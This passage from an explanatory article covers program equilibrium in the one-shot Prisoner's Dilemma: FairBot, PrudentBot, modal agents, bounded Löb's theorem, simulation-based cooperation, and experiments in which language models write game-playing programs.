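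Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if it finds none. PA cannot prove that a FairBot defects, because it would have to prove that some sentence has no proof, and so prove its own consistency. If two programs instead cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects, the same five steps show that both defect.

Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, found the first proof. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), he described a program that cooperates if it can prove that it and its opponent return the same value. He gave a tentative argument that two such programs cooperate. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a later post, points out that his condition is equivalent to FairBot's. Barasz and colleagues took their proof from an unpublished draft of his. In *Loebian cooperation version 2*, Slepnev showed that such a pair is an equilibrium.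 Each player gets 3 and could improve only by getting 5, which requires defecting while the opponent cooperates. An unexploitable opponent never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or different axioms. One might use PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus "PA is inconsistent". These systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the proof above is valid in each. FairBot can also cooperate with programs that don't search for proofs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that a proof-based FairBot forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The small probability ensures that nested simulations eventually stop.

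### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates whatever its input, and so gets 3 where it could have had 5. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had been working on these programs since 2012, already had a design that avoided this, but it could not cooperate with the original FairBot. At MIRI's workshop in April 2013, Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software that works out the result of a match. Near the end of the workshop, according to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), Christiano used what the group had learned to devise PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if both of these conditions hold:

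- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's second condition needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it contains no such proof exactly when it is consistent. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, but PA cannot. If PrudentBot checked both conditions in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

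We can now work out its matches:

- **CooperateBot** meets the first condition but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects and gets 5.
- **DefectBot** fails the first condition, so both programs defect.
- **FairBot** meets the second condition, as we have just seen. PA can check the proof in PA+1, so it can prove that this condition holds. What remains is FairBot's own rule, to cooperate if and only if PA proves that the opponent does. The five steps above then apply, and both cooperate.
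- **Another PrudentBot** also meets the second condition. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and hence that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The match again reduces to two FairBots, and both cooperate.

In the table, each entry gives the action and payoff of the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 |
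| DefectBot | D, C: 5, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 3, 3 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, C: 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 5, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, C: 3, 3 |

Over these four matches PrudentBot earns 12 points, FairBot 10, DefectBot 8 and CooperateBot 6. Its lead over FairBot comes entirely from exploiting CooperateBot.

### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

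Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against seeing it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated into something that put you in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it didn't. In game-theoretic terms, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus has cooperated, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to return the favour. Almost anything whose behaviour doesn't depend on predictions of yours can count as a CooperateBot in this way, and LaVictoire did not want an agent that makes concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

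This argument doesn't justify exploiting everyone who is trusting. As LaVictoire noted, some beings matter to us even though they can't predict what we will do. If you care about such a being enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, your payoffs are not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma and the argument does not apply.

A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of the paper raised a strategic objection to defecting against CooperateBot. The objection uses a series of programs with CooperateBot at level 0. Each higher-level program simulates its opponent against the program one level down, then copies what the opponent did. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, PrudentBot defects in return, and the same happens at every level above. FairBot cooperates with level 0, which leads to mutual cooperation at every level. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot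 scores 2 points more than FairBot against level 0 and 2 points fewer against every other level. Defecting against CooperateBot therefore gives a higher total score only if plain CooperateBots are more common than all the higher levels together. That seems likely if viruses and rocks count, but less so if the opponents are programs that people have written for the game.

Others find the second condition arbitrary because it tests how the opponent treats DefectBot, which is only a stand-in for how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot itself defected. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposed asking instead what the opponent would do if there were a proof that PrudentBot defects. The author then found that this version runs into trouble with FairBot, because the simulated FairBot would also have to assume that PA is consistent.

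### How to compute any match

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions towards it and towards simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot in PrudentBot's case. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they provably behave alike.

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what is provable about the other's, so the definition of the match is circular. Circular definitions often fail because they have no solution, like "this sentence is false", or more than one, like "this sentence is true", which could be either true or false. In an earlier approach, programs responded directly to each other's outputs, and some matches had no consistent outcome while others had several. Definitions based on provability avoid this problem. "This sentence is provable"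 is true, by Löb's theorem, and "this sentence is not provable" is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. By a theorem of provability logic, the study of how □ behaves, every definition in which a sentence refers to itself only inside a □ has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. This solution, called a fixed point, no longer refers to itself. For a match between modal agents, it is a statement about the consistency of PA, PA+1 and so on, which is either true or false.

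A computer can find the answer without searching for proofs. It works upwards through numbered levels, and at each level it counts a sentence as provable if the sentence is true at all lower levels. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so everything counts as provable, as it would if PA were inconsistent. Each program's action eventually stops changing, and the action it settles on is its real one:

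- Against another FairBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0, because everything is provable there. At level 1 it cooperates because its opponent cooperated at level 0, and so on forever.
- Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 but defects from level 1 onwards.
- Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 onwards.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. If PrudentBot's second condition used PA alone, this would make the condition fail at every later level. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which is false at level 0, so what happens there doesn't affect the condition.

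PrudentBot refers to a third program, and Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some such reference to provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only what is provable about its opponent's action towards X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X as well, so X cannot tell the two opponents apart and must cooperate with both.

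### Why no modal agent is best

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Modal agents cannot single out a program by its text, so this argument does not apply to them, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to calling PrudentBot the best modal agent.

TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot scores 1. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any reasonable standard for judging agents must therefore allow for an agent losing points to opponents that punish it for sensible decisions against other programs.

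A modal agent can also face two opponents that it should treat differently but cannot tell apart. JustBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. It therefore responds to every program exactly as FairBot does, so no modal agent can treat the two differently. The best response is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. A program that reads source code can do this by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else, which earns it 5 points against JustBot.

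WaitFairBot exploits the fact that a modal agent looks only a finite number of levels up. Version K of WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K. Above that, it cooperates if its opponent provably cooperates with it in PA+K. An agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level. If K is larger than that level, WaitFairBot still looks like DefectBot when the agent settles, so both end up defecting. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore misses out on cooperation with some version of WaitFairBot, while CooperateBot gets 3 from every version. Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof, because the full version had grown out of proportion to the result.

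A milder case appears in a comment under *Is there only one FairBot?*. An agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. But PrudentBot defects against this agent because PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues note that a PrudentBot that checks its second condition in a stronger system would cooperate with more programs at no extra risk. It will still miss some programs whatever system it uses.

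These obstacles do not rule out a useful standard of optimality for modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether one exists. They regard PrudentBot as good enough against the opponents one might expect, since nobody would write TrollBot or JustBot to win. LaVictoire thought the obstacles showed that modal agents are too narrow a class for formalising better decision theories.

### From programs to real agents

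Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs receive each other's source code with perfect reliability, and people can't read each other nearly so well. Even versions of the programs with limited proof length may need impossibly long computations. Governments and corporations may be a closer match than people, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results carry over to them in any simple way. LaVictoire and colleagues add that realistic agents would probably be uncertain about each other's code. They expect the results to extend to such agents only so far as deduction remains an important part of the agents' reasoning.

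The Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusually easy game to cooperate in, because it has only one obvious cooperative outcome to prove. In games with several, programs like FairBot would still have to settle on which one to aim for, and the theory doesn't explain how. The problem is harder still with three players, as in Barasz and colleagues' example of three programs that lose a fixed prize unless a majority agrees on how to divide it.

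## Cooperation under limited computing power, and between language models

The FairBot of 2014 can't be run in practice, because it searches for a proof of any length that its opponent cooperates. If there is no such proof, the search never ends, so FairBot would never defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues could still work out the results of matches with their level-by-level method, which needs no search but works only when both players are modal agents. A program that must handle any source code it receives has to stop searching at some point.

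Bounded FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It is still unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent does too. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and more recent work calls it DupocBot.

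It is much less obvious that two bounded FairBots cooperate, because an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs would not fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent expected both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect. Löb's theorem does not prove them wrong, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters.

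### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that keeps track of length. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the case that matters for FairBot, the theorem is:

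- If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

Suppose the system can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a short enough proof. Then p(k) is provable for all sufficiently large k. The theorem also covers limits on proof length that are smaller than k, provided they don't grow too slowly.

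Critch makes some assumptions about how long proofs are. The proof system must be able to use abbreviations and to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does (a billion takes 30 digits). If φ has a proof of n characters, the system must also be able to prove, in at most E(n) characters, that φ has such a proof. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers, though the theorem allows it to grow considerably faster.

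The proof follows the original one but also tracks proof lengths. The self-referential sentence becomes S(k), "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but more slowly than k. We first prove S(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Inserting a particular k then gives a proof for that k and adds about log k characters. Since g(k) grows faster than log k, the proof of S(k) fits within g(k) characters for large enough k, and p(k) follows.

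Now let p(k) be "bounded FairBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy":

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates. So □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the system can prove this for every k by reading the code.
2. By the bounded theorem, p(k) holds for every k above some K.
3. The program cooperates only if its search succeeds, so a proof of at most k characters must exist.

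The two programs can have different code and different limits. Critch lets each program's limit grow with the length of its opponent's code, since a proof about a long program is long. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within these limits will cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough.

The theorem establishes that some threshold K exists, but not how large it is, and neither Critch nor Duclaux and colleagues, who proved the result again for a fully specified system, calculated it. Even for a fact as simple as DefectBot defecting, Critch and colleagues estimate that a proof should need no more than a billion characters in any reasonable system, while ten are certainly too few. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound on E(n) instead of assuming one, and it grows like n¹⁶. For comparison, k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only from about 10³² onwards. The bound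 is an upper limit on E(n), so the real K may be far smaller, but it does not guarantee that a practical k would be large enough.

### FairBot against its mirror image

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, as their unbounded versions do, even though CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

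Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when bounded FairBot meets CupodBot. FairBot can't cooperate while CupodBot defects, because FairBot is unexploitable. That leaves three possibilities:

- Both cooperate. FairBot has then found a proof that CupodBot's search fails.
- Both defect. CupodBot has then found a proof that FairBot's search fails.
- FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Both searches have then failed.

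They conjectured the third. A direct proof would have to show that proving the failure of a search limited to k characters takes more than k characters. This is certainly true for some programs. Consider one that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would have established something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it defects. Nobody has a general way to tell how long a proof that a search fails must be.

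One way around this is to argue from symmetry. CupodBot is bounded FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, which suggests that the two must do opposite things. Critch and colleagues noticed this but saw a gap in the argument, because swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. Facts about one action might take fewer characters to prove than facts about the other.

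In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They also had to take care over how sentences refer to programs. A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, which exchanging the actions would leave unchanged. Their names for programs contain the action symbols, so the exchange turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's. The argument is then short:

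1. Take any proof and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The result is again a valid proof, with the same number of characters.
2. FairBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot". After the exchange, this sentence becomes "FairBot defects against CupodBot", which is exactly what CupodBot tries to prove.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, although FairBot had just proved that it cooperates. The system proves only truths, so this is impossible.
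5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and gets 5 points, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

The result holds for every k, however small, because the argument doesn't use an estimate of proof length. But the argument does depend on the proof system. If a system encodes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, exchanging the two can turn a valid proof into an invalid one, and the argument no longer applies.

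Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which runs to roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of those lines establish the bound on E(n). A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns (2026) covers the modal agents of 2014, which have no limit on proof length.

Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they answer an exercise by saying that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because "I cooperate" would be false, and the program would then defect. So "the program defects" is true if it is provable, and the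 bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the program does defect.

Swapping the actions doesn't help with PrudentBot, which relies on PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Suppose a bounded PrudentBot has the same limit k for both conditions. If it cooperates with bounded FairBot, or with its own copy, then the proof system can prove in about k characters that it has no proof of a contradiction of about k characters. Whether such a proof exists is an open problem, so one of the main results of 2014 has no bounded version yet.

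Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs with only partial information about each other, and found that better information generally made cooperation easier to sustain.

### Simulation in place of proof

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. The simulating program that can cooperate with FairBot comes from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It cooperates outright with some probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

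When two of these programs meet, each run has a 5 percent chance of being the last. The chain takes 20 runs on average and goes beyond 100 about 0.6 percent of the time. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, with nested simulations taking the place of earlier rounds. He also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games in this way.

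Unlike FairBot, the simulating program is slightly exploitable. On average, DefectBot gets 1.2 points against it, and the simulating program gets 0.95. DefectBot's owner could have got 3 points by submitting a cooperative program instead, so two simulating programs are a program equilibrium.

The simulator needs a source of random numbers and an opponent that eventually halts, but it doesn't need to analyse the opponent's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this an important advantage, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBot defects against an opponent it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it rewards programmers for writing code whose cooperation is easy to verify.

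Critch and colleagues also disagree with Oesterheld about speed. Their FairBot tries every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof, and Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A program that meets unfamiliar code has no known proof to try, so it needs a good search method. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two bounded FairBots with such a method could finish on an ordinary computer, but left building them as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues did not run their programs either, because a full search is impractical.

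Oesterheld's 2022 proof that the simulator and FairBot cooperate also uses Löb's theorem. Let A be "the simulator cooperates with FairBot":

1. If A is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, whether it cooperates outright or copies what FairBot does.
3. So if A is provable, A is true. By Löb's theorem A is provable, and both cooperate.

This proof uses the unbounded FairBot, and Oesterheld deliberately sets aside limits on proof length. The original PrudentBot defects against the simulator, because the simulator cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time and so can't be proved to always defect against it. The two cooperate if PrudentBot is changed to require only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least 90 percent, but not if the threshold is 99 percent.

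### Programs written by language models

Researchers wrote all the programs discussed so far with a particular result in mind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs. They first tested whether models can read this kind of code, using 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent of the time with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

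In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 played ten matches against each other, and the experimenters repeated this ten times for each pairing. Before each match, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and the history so far, then wrote a new Python program. The programs received each other's current code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. In a second game, they collected coins on a grid, and taking the opponent's coins counted as defection. The experimenters told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it was advantageous.

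The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon replaced code analysis with simple variants of tit for tat, which respond only to the opponent's earlier moves. One program for the coin game, written by an agent instructed to deceive, did use simulation. It worked out the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the best move, but it relied on a rule taken from the opponent's previous program and never read the current one. No program used proofs, and the experiment did not include formal verification.

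Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner judged the main matches by average score, but they report a cooperation rate for a smaller experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3. Two agents independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate if the opponent's code was similar in features such as keywords and length, which seems to work like a more tolerant CliqueBot. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. It is unclear from the rate how much the code comparison contributed, because the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Two programs that did only that would cooperate in every round without reading any code.

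In this experiment the players met repeatedly, which gives them another way to reward cooperation, and their programs had no proof checker. The results therefore don't test the theorems of 2014, which concern what particular programs do in a single round when they can search for proofs. The experiment does offer some evidence about whether anyone would choose to write a FairBot. These agents did not, even though they could read and write code of this kind, but in a repeated game they had little reason to.

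*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a one-shot game between agents that learn by gradient ascent, adjusting their parameters in small steps to raise their own payoffs. In the simplest version, each agent has one parameter. An agent's probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter and, γ times as strongly, with its opponent's. When an agent raises its parameter, it cooperates more, which lowers its payoff, but its opponent also cooperates more, which raises it. With the payoffs used here, and both agents cooperating about half the time, the gain exceeds the loss when γ is above 3/7, so selfish learning moves towards cooperation. Below 3/7, it moves towards defection.

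γ does the work that FairBot's code does, by making one player's action depend on the other's program, and in this version the experimenters set it by hand. In another version a small neural network had to learn the dependence as well. When it started above the threshold, the agents reached high payoffs, but when it started with no dependence at all, they did not reliably find their way to cooperation.
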